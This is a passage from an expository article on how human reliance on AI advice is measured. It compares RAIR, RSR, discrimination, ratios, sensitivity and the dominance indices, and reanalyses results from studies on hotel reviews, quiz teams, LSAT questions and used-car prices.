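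Both rates use only the four outcomes in which either the person's initial answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both. They exclude the other four, in which the AI confirms the initial answer, because these don't show whom the person relied on. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues added that agreement between the person's initial answers and the AI's can be mistaken for an ability to recognise good advice. But excluding these outcomes can discard a lot of data. In their example, an AI is right on ten items and wrong on ten, and the person is initially right on eight of the items the AI gets right and two of those it gets wrong. Only four of the 20 items remain, two for each rate.

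With more than two answer options, RSR also falls when a person switches from a correct answer to a third option that the AI did not suggest.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten report RAIR and nine report RSR. Later work has mostly used the definitions unchanged. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for instance, uses them in another experiment with genuine and deceptive reviews.

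### Two similar names

Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of rates "appropriateness of reliance" and write it as (RSR; RAIR), which is (0.60; 0.40) in the running example. The best possible pair is (1; 1), but they doubt that anyone will reach it because some AI errors are random. If a classifier always misjudged very short reviews, an attentive person could learn to distrust it on those reviews, but no one can learn to spot errors that follow no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were like that, the best policy would be to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI.

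"Appropriate reliance" has a different meaning in the 2023 paper. A team either achieves it or doesn't, and achieving it requires the person's final answers to be more accurate than those of either the person or the AI working alone. Researchers call this complementary team performance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses the term in the same way, so the two rates measure the degree of appropriate reliance, and the comparison of accuracies determines whether there is any. Despite the similar names, a training course could raise both of a person's rates, and so their "appropriateness of reliance", without producing "appropriate reliance".

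The 2022 paper instead counted reliance as appropriate when both rates were above 0.5, because a person who decided each two-option disagreement by tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on both. It treated an RSR below 0.5 as over-reliance and an RAIR below 0.5 as under-reliance. The person in the running example under-relies on the AI by this test.

### When the team beats the AI and the person

The rates determine the accuracy of the final answers if the person keeps every answer that the AI confirms. In that case

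right final answers = items both had right + RAIR × items only the AI had right + RSR × items only the person had right

The AI alone is right on the items both had right and the items only it had right. The person alone is right on the items both had right and the items only they had right. Subtracting each of these from the team's total gives

team − AI = RSR × items only the person had right − (1 − RAIR) × items only the AI had right

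team − person = RAIR × items only the AI had right − (1 − RSR) × items only the person had right

To beat the AI, the person must keep more correct answers when the advice is wrong than they miss by rejecting correct advice. To beat their own unaided score, they must correct more mistakes by following correct advice than they make by following wrong advice. In the running example, the difference from the AI's score is 0.60 × 15 − 0.60 × 25 = 9 − 15 = −6, and the difference from the person's unaided score is 0.40 × 25 − 0.40 × 15 = 10 − 6 = +4. With 100 items, these differences are in percentage points. Because the team scores below the AI, it does not show appropriate reliance in the 2023 sense.

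Schemmer and colleagues state only the first condition and present it as the test for complementary team performance, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose the rates stay at 0.40 and 0.60 but the person is the stronger partner. Both are right on 45 items, only the AI on 5 and only the person on 25. The first condition holds, since 0.60 × 25 = 15 and 0.60 × 5 = 3. The team gets 45 + 2 + 15 = 62 items right, which is more than the AI's 50 but fewer than the 70 the person would have got right without advice.

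Taken together, the two conditions put limits on the mix of items:

(1 − RSR) / RAIR < items only the AI had right / items only the person had right < RSR / (1 − RAIR)

Multiplying out the two outer terms shows that a ratio can lie between them only if RAIR + RSR is greater than 1. In the running example, the sum is exactly 1, so this person could not beat both the AI and their unaided self on any mix of items.

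A person can meet either the 2022 or the 2023 definition of appropriate reliance while failing the other. On the running example's 100 items, a person who accepted 22 of the 25 corrections and kept 6 of the 15 right answers would finish with 73 right, more than the AI's 70. That is appropriate reliance by the later definition but over-reliance by the earlier one, because RSR is only 0.40. Someone who accepted 14 corrections and kept 9 right answers would have both rates above 0.5 but finish with 68 right, which passes the earlier test and fails the later one. The later definition is more useful to a hospital that wants fewer wrong diagnoses, but its verdict depends on which items the study happened to include, which is a drawback for a researcher who wants to know how a person treats advice.

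*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed public data from two experiments that allow a rough check of the assumption that people keep confirmed answers. In one, 244 non-experts each made 24 judgments about art. In the other, 223 participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology each made 24 judgments about dermatology. The AI was wrong on five items in each experiment. If participants who are initially wrong on those items stay wrong, the group's final accuracy on them should be its initial accuracy multiplied by RSR.

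| Task | RAIR | RSR | Initial accuracy, wrong advice | Initial accuracy × RSR | Final accuracy, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.306 | 0.666 | 51.2% | 34.1% | 34.0% |
| Dermatology | 0.100 | 0.851 | 51.0% | 43.4% | 43.9% |

The prediction is almost exactly right for art and half a point too low for dermatology. This checks only the averages for items with wrong advice, but the assumption seems safe enough there.

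Liu treats RAIR and RSR as descriptions of how people use advice, which can help explain their accuracy but can't replace it as a measure. In the dermatology data, for example, the RSR of 0.851 seems high, and it meant that each participant kept about 2.2 right answers on the five items where the AI was wrong. But these participants accepted only a tenth of the AI's corrections. Because the AI was 79% accurate, they could have beaten it overall only by being right from the start on about 87% of the 19 items where its advice was correct.

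### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues used the two rates to test whether explanations help people use advice. All participants saw the AI's verdict on each review, and half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier. The highlighting showed whether each word had pushed the classifier towards "genuine" or "deceptive" and how strongly, as estimated by a common technique called LIME. The researchers excluded one participant who failed a check, which left 100 people who saw only verdicts and 99 who also saw explanations.

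Participants first heard in general terms how the AI worked, but not how accurate it was. They practised on two reviews with feedback, then judged the 16 test reviews without feedback. They rated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's advice.

The researchers expected highlighting to raise RAIR, because a person who has just made a mistake may need to learn something before accepting a correction. They compare this to a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. If someone says it is a dog and points to its doglike features, the child can check the claim and learn from it. The researchers did not predict whether highlighting would raise or lower RSR, because highlighted words could expose the AI's bad reasoning but could also make bad advice look competent.

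| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy of initial answers | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.94% | 56.30% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.56 points | +2.45 points |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

RAIR was about nine points higher with highlighting, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). In a model that also included trust and confidence, the effect was significant only at the 10% level. RSR did not differ significantly (p = 0.54), although the data are also consistent with a fall of about ten points. The researchers conclude that highlighting reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more often. The evidence for reduced under-reliance is modest, and the rest of the conclusion relies on the lack of a significant difference in RSR.

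The accuracy results are consistent with this. Plain verdicts made people slightly less accurate and verdicts with highlighting made them slightly more accurate, and the difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02). However, about two fifths of that difference arose because the highlighting group was less accurate to begin with, and the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly.

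Neither group showed appropriate reliance in the 2023 sense, because neither group's final answers were significantly more accurate than its initial ones. The AI was easy to beat because it was right on only half of the chosen reviews. The verdict-only group's final answers were better than the AI's but worse than its own initial answers, which makes it a real example of the gap in the published condition.

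Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR of about 72% as a sign that participants were good at recognising wrong advice. This is hard to accept for two reasons. Anyone who rarely switches will have a high RSR. Also, with two options, a person who knew the answer to 10% of the reviews and guessed on the rest would be right 55% of the time, about as often as these participants were. Most of their right answers could therefore have been lucky guesses, and keeping a lucky guess doesn't require spotting an error in the advice. The possibility of lucky guesses also weakens the 2022 paper's suggestion that wrong advice should be easier to recognise than correct advice because the person has, by definition, been able to solve the item.

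After the last review, participants rated their trust in the AI on four statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Highlighting had no detectable effect on trust, but people who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR (p < 0.01 for both). Trust may have made them more willing to take any advice, good or bad. Alternatively, they may have said they trusted the AI because they had just followed it on many reviews.

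The researchers also report that highlighting made people more confident after seeing the advice, and that this increase accounts for part of highlighting's effect on RAIR. However, their results table shows a larger change in confidence in the verdict-only group (0.19 against 0.06), so it is unclear how highlighting affected confidence.

### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

Gor and colleagues studied experienced quiz players, a very different group from online participants guessing at hotel reviews. The quiz players competed for their teams' scores on questions designed to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AIs. Their AI teammates were 16 systems from an open competition, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with accuracies between 30% and 80%. The data contain 1,440 two-stage answers.

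Gor and colleagues take their two error types from the 2023 paper. A team under-relies if it was initially wrong, at least one AI was right, and the team kept its answer. It over-relies if it was initially right and changed its answer when at least one AI was wrong. The rates of these errors should be close to 1 − RAIR and 1 − RSR, respectively. Gor and colleagues report 3.9% for under-reliance and 1.7% for over-reliance, or 3.7% and 1.5% in the July 2026 conference version. The quiz players' error rates look very low next to the hotel-review results, but less so when broken down by whether an AI supported the team.

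| AI support for the team's initial answer | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI agreed with the team | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |
| All | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |

The 62 cases in which neither AI agreed with the team's right answer are the closest match to the hotel reviews. Teams abandoned their right answer in about eight of them, which suggests an RSR of roughly 87% instead of 98%. The margin of error is wide because there are so few cases.

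The paper gives a rate of over 10% for two AIs agreeing on a wrong answer. That rate probably belongs to these 62 cases, because the appendix lists no over-reliance in 421 cases where the AIs agreed. The denominators for the two errors also add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 answers, even though no initial answer can be both right and wrong. The rates are best read as approximate.

The definition of under-reliance is also looser here than in the hotel-review study. A team that switches from one wrong answer to another does not count as under-relying, because it changed its answer, even though it failed to take the correct advice. When a team was wrong and a correct answer was available, the team adopted it 94.4% of the time, which is the better estimate of RAIR.

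Even so, 94.4% is far above the 30% to 39% for hotel reviews. Much of the difference probably arises because the two studies counted different things as initial mistakes. The hotel-review participants had to choose one of two labels every time, while the quiz teams could say they had no answer. In 820 of the 998 cases behind the under-reliance rate, the teams had no answer or were unsure of it. They failed to change their answer in only 1.1% of those cases, compared with 16.9% of the cases where they were confident and wrong. RAIR treats a missing answer and a confident wrong answer as the same kind of mistake, although a team with no answer gives up nothing by taking the AI's.

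When a team was wrong, support from one AI made it especially likely to keep its answer. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other gave the right one, and the team kept its answer in 20 of them. These few cases account for about half of the under-reliance in the study.

The teams showed appropriate reliance by the 2023 definition. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their initial answers and 59.4% for an AI picked at random. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have been right 77.6% of the time.

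That last figure is slightly higher than perfect scores on both rates could explain. The team or at least one of its AIs initially had the right answer on 81.2% of the questions, so a team with an RAIR and an RSR of 1 that changed nothing else would have scored exactly that. The rest must come from questions that the team and all its AIs initially got wrong. Gor and colleagues found that teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of such cases, presumably sometimes because a wrong suggestion or its explanation contained a useful clue.

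## Telling good and bad advice apart, or just switching often

The quiz teams adopted about 94% of the correct answers their AIs offered, and abandoned their own correct answer only about 13% of the time when neither AI supported it. A general habit of switching, or of keeping one's own answer, could not produce rates so far apart. In most experiments the gap is much smaller, and then RAIR and RSR are hard to interpret separately, because each depends on both how readily a person adopts contrary advice and whether the person adopts it more readily when it is correct.

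If someone ignores the content of the advice and switches at random with probability s, their RAIR will be s on average and their RSR will be 1 − s. Always switching, never switching and tossing a coin correspond to s = 1, 0 and 0.5. Someone who switches at random one time in ten will have an RSR of 0.9 on average, and would seem good at spotting the AI's errors if a researcher reported only their RSR.

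The remedy is to compare RAIR with the harmful switch rate, which is 1 − RSR, the share of initially right answers that a person gives up for wrong advice:

discrimination = RAIR − harmful switch rate

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, divide instead of subtracting, and call the result the appropriate reliance ratio:

ratio = RAIR / harmful switch rate

A random switcher has a discrimination of 0 and a ratio of 1, whatever the value of s. So does the person in the running example, with 0.40 − 0.40 = 0 and 0.40/0.40 = 1. Discrimination also equals RAIR + RSR − 1. As shown earlier, a person can beat both the AI and their unaided self only if these two rates add up to more than 1, so they need positive discrimination.

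In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten data sets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos. People adopted contrary advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so discrimination was 14 percentage points and the ratio was 1.7.

Positive discrimination doesn't prove that people examined the advice. They may know which of their own answers were guesses, as the quiz teams did when they had no answer at all. Differences in item difficulty can also create a gap. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, settles each disagreement. This person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. That 18-point gap is larger than the 14-point gap for people who saw the advice.

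### The hotel reviews again

The two measures change the interpretation of the 2023 hotel-review experiment, in which half of the participants saw the AI's verdicts with the influential words highlighted.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct contrary advice adopted (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Wrong contrary advice adopted (harmful switch rate) | 28.1% | 30.6% |
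| Discrimination | 1.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Ratio | 1.05 | 1.27 |

Without highlighting, people adopted wrong advice almost as often as correct advice, so their RSR of 72% is no evidence that they could recognise the AI's mistakes.

Discrimination was 6.9 points higher with highlighting, but this increase could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues report a standard error of about three points for each of the four rates. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the increase is √(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −5 to 19. Taken alone, the 8.3 points with highlighting are barely distinguishable from zero and the 1.5 points without it are not, but this doesn't show that the groups differ.

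Assuming independence probably makes the interval too wide. People who switch readily will tend to do so for both kinds of advice, and when two rates rise and fall together, their difference varies less. But the increase would be significant only if the correlation between a person's two rates reached about 0.66, which is unlikely when each rate is based on only about four reviews per person.

Schemmer and colleagues found no significant fall in RSR and inferred that highlighting did not simply make people rely on the AI more. Testing the change in discrimination is a more direct way to check this than testing each rate separately and comparing the results.

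Highlighting looks better when judged by accuracy. The AI was right on only half of the chosen reviews, slightly less often than the participants, so extra switching at random would have lowered their accuracy a little. Instead, the change in accuracy after advice was four points better with highlighting (p = 0.02). If people and the AI initially disagreed on about half of the reviews, the average rates account for only about half of those four points. The rest may come from how the researchers averaged over participants, or from reviews where people changed an answer that the AI had confirmed. Highlighting may well have helped people tell good advice from bad, but showing this would take a larger study.

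### The amount and the quality of reliance

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make the general case for reporting how much people rely on an AI separately from how well they do it. They consider one-stage designs with two options, where the amount of reliance is the agreement rate. If people follow correct and wrong advice equally often, their expected accuracy is

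accuracy = (1 − AI accuracy) + (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × agreement rate

Suppose people choose between two options and are equally likely to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, their accuracy is 30% plus 0.4 times their agreement rate. A redesign that raises agreement from 50% to 90% would raise accuracy from 50% to 66%, even if nobody became better at spotting errors.

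The same accuracy can also hide opposite effects. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation for the advice of such an AI, and the split by correctness follows from their figures:

| | Agreement rate | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation A | 30% | 43% | 0% | 60% |
| Explanation B | 90% | 86% | 100% | 60% |

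Explanations A and B both raise accuracy by ten points. With A, people follow less advice, but none of the advice they follow is wrong. With B, they follow all the wrong advice and reject only correct advice. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would rate the two equally, but B would do serious harm if the AI became less reliable.

Even beating the AI in a short experiment is weak evidence that a person can tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on seven of ten items and a person follows seven pieces of its advice at random, the person has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

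When a study records initial answers, the gain in accuracy can be divided into the same two parts. Substituting RAIR = harmful switch rate + discrimination into the earlier formula for the gain over the unaided person gives

team − person = harmful switch rate × (items only the AI had right − items only the person had right) + discrimination × items only the AI had right

In the running example, this is 0.40 × (25 − 15) + 0 × 25 = 4. The whole four-point improvement came from switching to a more accurate partner 40% of the time. If the person had switched 80% of the time, still without telling good advice from bad, the improvement would have been eight points.

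Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score, Q, for the quality of reliance. It places a person's accuracy between the lowest and highest that their agreement rate allows, with 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest. For two earlier experiments with explanations, they calculate a Q of 0.22 to 0.29 (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) and 0.50 to 0.53 (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024). They consider such comparisons between studies meaningful because Q does not depend on the AI's accuracy.

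Q still depends partly on the AI's accuracy. For people who agree with the AI more often than it is right, blind following gives a Q of 1 minus that accuracy, which is 0.33 for the 2021 experiment and about 0.43 for the 2024 one. Some of the difference between the two experiments' scores therefore has nothing to do with discernment. Subtracting the rate at which people follow wrong advice from the rate at which they follow correct advice avoids this problem, because blind following always gives zero. Participants in the 2021 experiment followed correct advice two to six percentage points less often than wrong advice, while those in the 2024 experiment followed it 11 to 17 points more often.

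Neither the difference nor Q removes overlap in a one-stage study. The person in the running example agrees with the AI on 76% of items, so the formula for blind following predicts 60.4% accuracy. Their actual accuracy is 64%. The extra 3.6 points come from what the person knew before seeing any advice, even though they look like discernment.

### Warnings about a language model's answers

Bo and colleagues tested whether three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, would make people use it more carefully. In a two-stage experiment, 400 people each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The researchers prepared right and wrong advice and showed participants a random mix.

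One group saw plain answers with an explanation. Another saw the same text followed by a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw an argument that only implied the answer, so they had to work it out. The table gives the results for the LSAT questions.

| Advice | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Difference | Ratio |
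|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 1.54 |

The highlighting and the implied answers both significantly reduced the adoption of wrong advice, so a researcher who looked only at wrong advice would have preferred one of them. But the highlighting also reduced the adoption of correct advice by 14 points (not statistically significant), so most of its apparent benefit was a general reluctance to switch. Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce overreliance but mostly fail to make reliance more appropriate.

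They make an exception for the disclaimer, the only change that significantly raised the ratio (p = 0.04). It would be surprising if a single standard sentence improved people's judgment of logical arguments, and the evidence is weak. The test seems to be one-sided, because conditions with identical rates have a p-value of 0.5, so a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The result is also the only significant one among 12 comparisons of ratios across the two tasks. In the jar task, the disclaimer had no significant effect on the ratio.

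The LSAT rates also differ slightly from RAIR and the harmful switch rate, because the questions had five options and Bo and colleagues count a move from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. Only 36% of initial answers were right, so when the model was wrong and the person disagreed with it, the person was probably also wrong at least half the time. Switching from one wrong answer to another did not reduce accuracy, but it still suggests that the person was not telling good arguments from bad ones. People's confidence also rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the model than after right ones, which suggests the same thing.

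### Used-car prices and agreeing assessments

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether explanations affect the use of correct and wrong advice differently. In this one-stage experiment, 240 people with experience buying used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 advised them based on each listing's photographs and technical specifications, and was right on 75% of the listings. Some groups also saw an explanation, or the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

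| Shown with the overall verdict | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

From the top row to the bottom row, accuracy rose by about five points and the difference rose by about one. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people mostly just followed the AI more often, which improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right. They use "appropriate reliance" to mean final accuracy, so by their definition explanations did make reliance more appropriate.

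Explanations made people significantly more likely to follow correct advice (p = 0.007) but not wrong advice (p = 0.515), much as highlighting had done for hotel reviews. However, the researchers found no significant difference between the two effects (p ≈ 0.4), and they warn against inferring that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The test can't rule out a modest benefit, partly because only a quarter of the advice was wrong.

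Overlap complicates the comparison slightly. Random assignment should make it similar in every group, but as the running example showed, extra switching at random narrows the gap between agreement with correct advice and agreement with wrong advice. If people in the bottom row had merely switched more often at random, the rate at which they followed wrong advice should have risen to about 69%, but it rose only to 64.6%. They may therefore have been slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, although with 240 wrong-advice decisions per group, chance could easily explain the difference.

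The separate verdicts had an effect only when they agreed. Seeing two agreeing verdicts made people follow correct advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and wrong advice 75.0% of the time, up from 62.5%. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed, so agreement gave no information about whether the AI was right. Accuracy on the listings where the verdicts agreed still rose by 3.8 points, while the difference between how often people followed correct and wrong advice shrank from 8.3 to 5 points.

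### Choosing a difference, a ratio or the raw pair

The jar task shows how a ratio can exaggerate an improvement. Bo and colleagues counted advice as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's first estimate. Under their strictest rule, a person relied on the advice only if they moved their estimate almost all the way to it. People did this for 47% of good advice and 32% of bad when the advice was plain, and for 39% and 21% when it came with the disclaimer. The ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.91, but the difference rose only from 15 to 18 points. Neither measure shows that people relied on less of the good advice with the disclaimer.

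The ratio also depends on whether a researcher counts switching or staying. Suppose Anna and Ben each face the disagreements in the running example, 25 with correct advice and 15 with wrong advice. Anna adopts 80% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice, and Ben adopts 40% and 20%.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
| Ratio for switching (RAIR / harmful switch rate) | 1.33 | 2 |
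| Ratio for staying (RSR / (1 − RAIR)) | 2 | 1.33 |
| Mistakes corrected | 20 | 10 |
| Right answers lost | 9 | 3 |
| Net gain | 11 | 7 |

Ben looks better by the ratio for switching and Anna by the ratio for staying, although they are equally good at telling good advice from bad. The difference is therefore usually the better summary for comparing groups in an experiment. It is also easy to test, and it remains defined when nobody makes a harmful switch, whereas the ratio would require dividing by zero.

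The ratio is more useful for judging a particular switch. Multiplying it by the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement gives the odds that a switch was right. Ben's odds are 25/15 × 2 = 10/3, or ten good switches for every three bad ones. A hospital deciding how often to double-check a doctor's changed diagnoses would need this figure.

One weakness of the difference is that it is necessarily small for people who rarely switch. Someone who adopts 10% of correct advice and 1% of wrong advice has a discrimination of nine points, the same as someone who adopts 50% and 41%, although the cautious person's switches are far more selective. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a measure that allows for this:

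sensitivity = z(RAIR) − z(harmful switch rate)

Here z converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. Sensitivity is about 1.04 for the cautious person and 0.23 for the other. A companion measure called the criterion describes how much evidence a person requires before switching. Sensitivity assumes a particular model of how people weigh evidence, and it becomes infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. For such cases, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half to the count and one to the total before computing each rate.

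Researchers can also apply these measures to the task instead of the advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of words contained a given theme. AI recommendations made people more inclined to say it did, without significantly changing their sensitivity or overall accuracy. Sensitivity here is the ability to tell real themes from false ones, and a person could be good at that without being able to tell when the AI is wrong.

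Researchers should report RAIR and RSR alongside whichever summary they choose, with the number of disagreements behind each. Readers can compute the difference, the ratio and the sensitivity from these two values, but they can't recover the two values from a discrimination of 20 points. They also need both values to weigh the two kinds of error. If losing a right answer is three times as bad as correcting a mistake is good, Anna's 20 corrections and nine losses come to a net loss of seven, while Ben's ten corrections and three losses come to a net gain of one.

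## Indices built on all eight outcomes

Discrimination, like RAIR and RSR, leaves out every item where the AI confirms the person's initial answer, which is 60 of the 100 items in the running example. A research group at the University of Milano-Bicocca has built indices that include these items. In 2023, Cabitza and colleagues set out to measure technology dominance, an AI's influence on human judgment, and Campagner and colleagues later extended the set of indices. Few others have taken this approach. Raees and Papangelis place only two of their 22 studies under this "dominance" view.

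The group's labels need translating.

| Initial answer, advice, final answer | Label | In plain words | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | Beneficial reliance | Keeps a right answer that the AI confirms | 45 |
| Right, right, wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | Abandons a right answer that the AI confirms | 0 |
| Wrong, right, right | Beneficial over-reliance | Accepts a correction | 10 |
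| Wrong, right, wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | Rejects a correction | 15 |
| Right, wrong, right | Beneficial self-reliance | Keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 9 |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | Gives up a right answer for wrong advice | 6 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Beneficial under-reliance | Corrects a mistake that the AI shares | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Detrimental reliance | Keeps a mistake that the AI shares | 15 |

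"Beneficial" and "detrimental" refer only to whether the final answer is right. "Over-reliance" covers any switch to the AI's answer.

### Two odds ratios

Campagner and colleagues measure the two kinds of error with odds ratios, where N is the number of all items:

automation bias = [right answers given up / (N − right answers given up)] × [(N − right answers kept) / right answers kept]

self-anchoring bias = [corrections rejected / (N − corrections rejected)] × [(N − corrections accepted) / corrections accepted]

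"Given up" and "kept" refer to items where only the person was initially right. *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy* (Natali, Campagner and Cabitza, 2024), which describes the group's online tool, gives the same formulas but still calls self-anchoring bias "detrimental algorithmic aversion".

In the running example, automation bias is (6/94) × (91/9) = 0.65 and self-anchoring bias is (15/85) × (90/10) = 1.59. Both are close to figures that RSR and RAIR supply without any help from the other items:

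(1 − RSR) / RSR = 6/9 = 0.67

(1 − RAIR) / RAIR = 15/10 = 1.50

The small differences come from the terms that contain N. If the person answered another 900 items and the AI confirmed every answer, automation bias would rise from 0.645 to 0.665, even closer to 0.667.

Campagner and colleagues nevertheless count the use of all N items as an advantage over RSR, because a larger sample can reduce statistical uncertainty. A formula in *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) can be used to test this. It estimates the variance of each log odds ratio by adding the reciprocals of the four counts. For automation bias in the running example, that is 1/6 + 1/94 + 1/9 + 1/91 = 0.299. The simple odds of 6 to 9 have a log variance of 1/6 + 1/9 = 0.278. The extra items make the estimate slightly less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 1.89 instead of 0.24 to 1.87. Adding the 900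 confirmed answers would only bring the interval back to 0.24 to 1.87, because all the information about how this person handles wrong advice comes from the 15 items where only they were right.

Automation bias equals 1 when a person gives up as many right answers as they keep, which is an RSR of 0.5. The paper also mistakenly states that it equals 1 if and only if RSR is 0. When RSR is 0, the person has kept no right answers, so the formula divides by zero and the index has no finite value.

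Campagner and colleagues treat values below or close to 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. A doctor who abandons 45% of their right answers when the AI is wrong would pass that test, though most hospitals would probably want to know about the problem.

Schemmer and colleagues define the "appropriateness of reliance" as the pair of rates, RAIR and RSR, with (1; 1) as the ideal. Campagner and colleagues also criticize it as uninformative, mistakenly treating it as a single number that can take only two values, 1 when both rates are 1 and 0 otherwise. A pair is awkward for ranking AI systems, but the two bias indices are a pair as well.

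### Counting changes in confidence

For a single number, the group offers an appropriate reliance score. It is the share of all items on which one of five things happens:

- The person accepts a correction.
- The person keeps a right answer against wrong advice.
- The person corrects a mistake that the AI shares.
- The AI confirms a right answer and the person's confidence rises.
- The AI confirms a wrong answer and the person's confidence falls.

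The last two items on the list require confidence ratings before and after the advice, and they can make up most of the score. In the running example, the answers alone contribute 10 + 9 + 0 = 19 items. With those same answers, the score is 0.19 if the person never changes a confidence rating. It is 0.64 if their confidence rises every time the AI agrees with them, because the 45 right answers that the AI confirmed then count too.

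The 0.64 is also the person's final accuracy. Anyone who becomes more confident after every confirmation has an "appropriate reliance" equal to their final accuracy, because they get credit for all their right final answers and for nothing else.

Campagner and colleagues then correct the score for chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

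The expected value is calculated by assuming that the person's decisions are independent of the AI's and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. The published results imply expected values of about 0.50 to 0.56. At 0.50, the person whose ratings never change would score 1 − 0.81/0.50 = −0.62, and the one who always becomes more confident would score 1 − 0.36/0.50 = 0.28.

The assumption about confidence doesn't allow for ratings that stay the same, which must be common on a scale with only four or six points. An unchanged rating gets no credit, while the chance model gives credit for half of all confirmed answers. A negative score may therefore mean only that people seldom changed their confidence ratings.

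The influence index avoids confidence altogether:

influence index = chance-corrected agreement between final answer and advice − chance-corrected agreement between initial answer and advice

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when two parties agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. In the running example, agreement rises from 60% to 76%. If both options are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and the index is (0.76 − 0.50)/0.50 − (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32. The index would also be 0.32 if all 16 switches had been mistakes. It is a fine measure of how far the AI moved someone's answers, but Campagner and colleagues also use it to identify which doctors benefited most from the advice, which it can't show.

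### Is greater confidence a form of reliance?

Recording confidence makes sense, since a confirmation that makes a doctor surer can affect the patient even if the diagnosis stays the same. Calling the change "reliance" is harder to defend, because Campagner and colleagues define reliance as the observable decision to follow or override a recommendation, and count changes in confidence as influence. *Assessing appropriate reliance*, the 2024 outline of the framework by Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues, presents this move from reliance to influence as the framework's main purpose. By these definitions, a doctor who grows more confident in an unchanged answer has been influenced, but whether they relied on the AI remains unknown.

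It is also unclear why confidence should fall when the AI confirms a wrong answer. The person in the running example is right on 60% of all items, but they are right on 75% of the items where the AI agrees with them (45 of 60). They have good reason to feel surer after any confirmation, because they can't tell which 15 of the 60 are shared mistakes. Yet they get credit on those 15 only if their confidence falls after the AI agrees. That fall may come from second thoughts unrelated to the AI.

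When the AI confirms a right answer, people asked to rate their confidence twice may also give a higher second rating simply because they have looked at the case for longer. Only a comparison group that rates twice without advice could rule this out. A doctor who starts at the top of the scale cannot give a higher second rating, so justified certainty counts as a failure to rely appropriately.

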